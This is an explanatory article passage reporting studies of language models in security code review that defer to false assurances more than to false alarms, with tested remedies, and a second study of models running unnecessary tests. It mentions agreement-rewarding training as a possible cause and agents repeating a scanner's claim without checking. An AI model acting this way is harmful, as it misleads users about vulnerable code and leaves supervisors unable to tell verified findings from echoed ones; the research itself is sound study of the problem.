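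Some notes were true. Others were false assurances that vulnerable code contained a safety check, or false alarms that repaired code lacked one. Liu and Gao compared each kind of false note with true notes about the same operations to separate the effect of the falsehood from the effect of having a note.

One model, deepseek-chat, recognised 75% of the vulnerable functions when the notes were true and 64% when they gave false assurances. It correctly cleared 67% of repaired functions when the notes were true and 79% when they raised false alarms, apparently because the alarm led it to look for the supposedly missing check and find it. In its written answers, it disputed 80% of false alarms but only 28% of false assurances.

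Liu and Gao then registered a prediction before testing seven more models. On average, false assurances again moved the models' verdicts towards the false claim more than false alarms did. The size of the effect varied, and one model that classified nearly everything as vulnerable hardly responded to either kind of note. A false assurance resembles an alarm that stays silent when something is wrong, so being misled by one looks like the omission errors that people make with conventional aids.

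### Which instructions reduced deference

Liu and Gao tried several remedies that researchers have also tried with people. They reworded the assurances as claims to verify. They had the model give a verdict before it saw the notes, then reconsider after seeing them. They also had it check each note against the code in a separate step, then showed it which notes the code contradicted before asking for a verdict. The table gives accuracy on vulnerable functions with false assurances.

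| Remedy and model | Without the remedy | With the remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Reworded notes, first test (deepseek-chat) | 64% | 82% |
| Reworded notes, new functions (deepseek-chat) | 38% | 45% |
| Verdict before seeing notes (deepseek-chat) | 59% | about 64% |
| Separate checking step (deepseek-chat) | 54% | 66% |
| Separate checking step (qwen-plus) | 78% | 84% |

Rewording looked highly effective on the first set of functions, but the gain on new functions was much smaller and could have been chance. The researchers had picked it as the best of four remedies on the first set, and the best of several results is often partly luck. This problem is especially serious in research on language models because anyone can write and test dozens of prompts in a day.

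Committing to a verdict first did little against false assurances, although it helped the model use true notes. The separate checking step significantly reduced deepseek-chat's errors in a prespecified test without lowering its accuracy with true notes. The gain for qwen-plus was half as large and not significant. The caution in the medical prompts changed the models' answers considerably, but these results suggest that deployers should not assume a sensible instruction will work and need to test each one on cases that were not used to choose it.

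### Similar behaviour, different causes

The asymmetry may arise because an alarm gives the reader something to look for, while an assurance suggests that someone has already looked. Liu and Gao think the models' answers fit this explanation, and they found some support for it by asking deepseek-chat directly whether individual notes were true. The model refuted 76% of false assurances and 79% of false alarms, so it could recognise most of the false assurances that had misled it. But they acknowledge that the study does not demonstrate the mechanism. Training that rewards agreement with users might also make a model accept statements that shorten its task, and a prompt about security might give alarms more weight.

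People's lapses often have causes that do not obviously apply to a model. Skitka's students missed events while looking at another task, and the engineering students who supervised a life-support system had to click to see each reading. Liu and Gao's models were given the whole function and all the notes, with no second task and no pay at stake. A model might also reproduce a pattern from the human writing it learned from, without anything like fatigue or distraction. Its written reasoning can't establish the cause, because the reasons a model gives may not be what determined its answer.

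People who decide before seeing an AI's recommendation tend to overrely on it less, but the same procedure barely helped deepseek-chat when it was given false assurances. Models may therefore accept false assurances for a different reason than people overrely on AI, though this is one result from one model. A stronger test would vary something that matters under only one explanation. For example, if a model accepts false assurances because it stops searching too soon, allowing it more reasoning should help. Two of the models that Liu and Gao tested used extended reasoning. One was not misled at all, and the other's accuracy fell from 97% to 83%, though on only 29 functions.

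In *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?*, Chu and Huang (2026) gave seven language models 324 scenarios in which they had to decide when to rely on, test or help an imperfect partner. Each scenario stated the partner's behaviour and the cost of every action, so the researchers could calculate the best choice. GPT-5.6 Sol made the best choice at all three stages in 96.9% of scenarios, while the other models did so in 56.5% to 81.5%.

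Several models ran tests they did not need. In 32 scenarios where it was best not to test, Claude Sonnet 5 tested in 29 and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 26. Across all seven models, 61 of the 108 unnecessary tests could not have improved any later decision. Schuler's students also checked more often than was optimal, but they had to learn from experience how accurate their detector was, while the models were given the relevant probabilities and costs in writing. Giving the models the exact odds at each step corrected some mistakes and introduced others, so poor estimates of the partner's reliability were not the only cause.

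Chu and Huang tested whether models could work out a good policy from complete information, while Liu and Gao tested whether models noticed a false claim when nothing prompted them to doubt it. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the first test therefore does not show that it would resist a false assurance in a code review, where nobody states how often the analyser is wrong.

When an agent relies on another tool, the person supervising it can mistake one error for two independent confirmations. Suppose a scanner wrongly reports that a program checks its input, and the agent repeats the claim. To judge how much to trust the claim, the supervisor needs to see whether the agent examined the code or only read the scanner's report.
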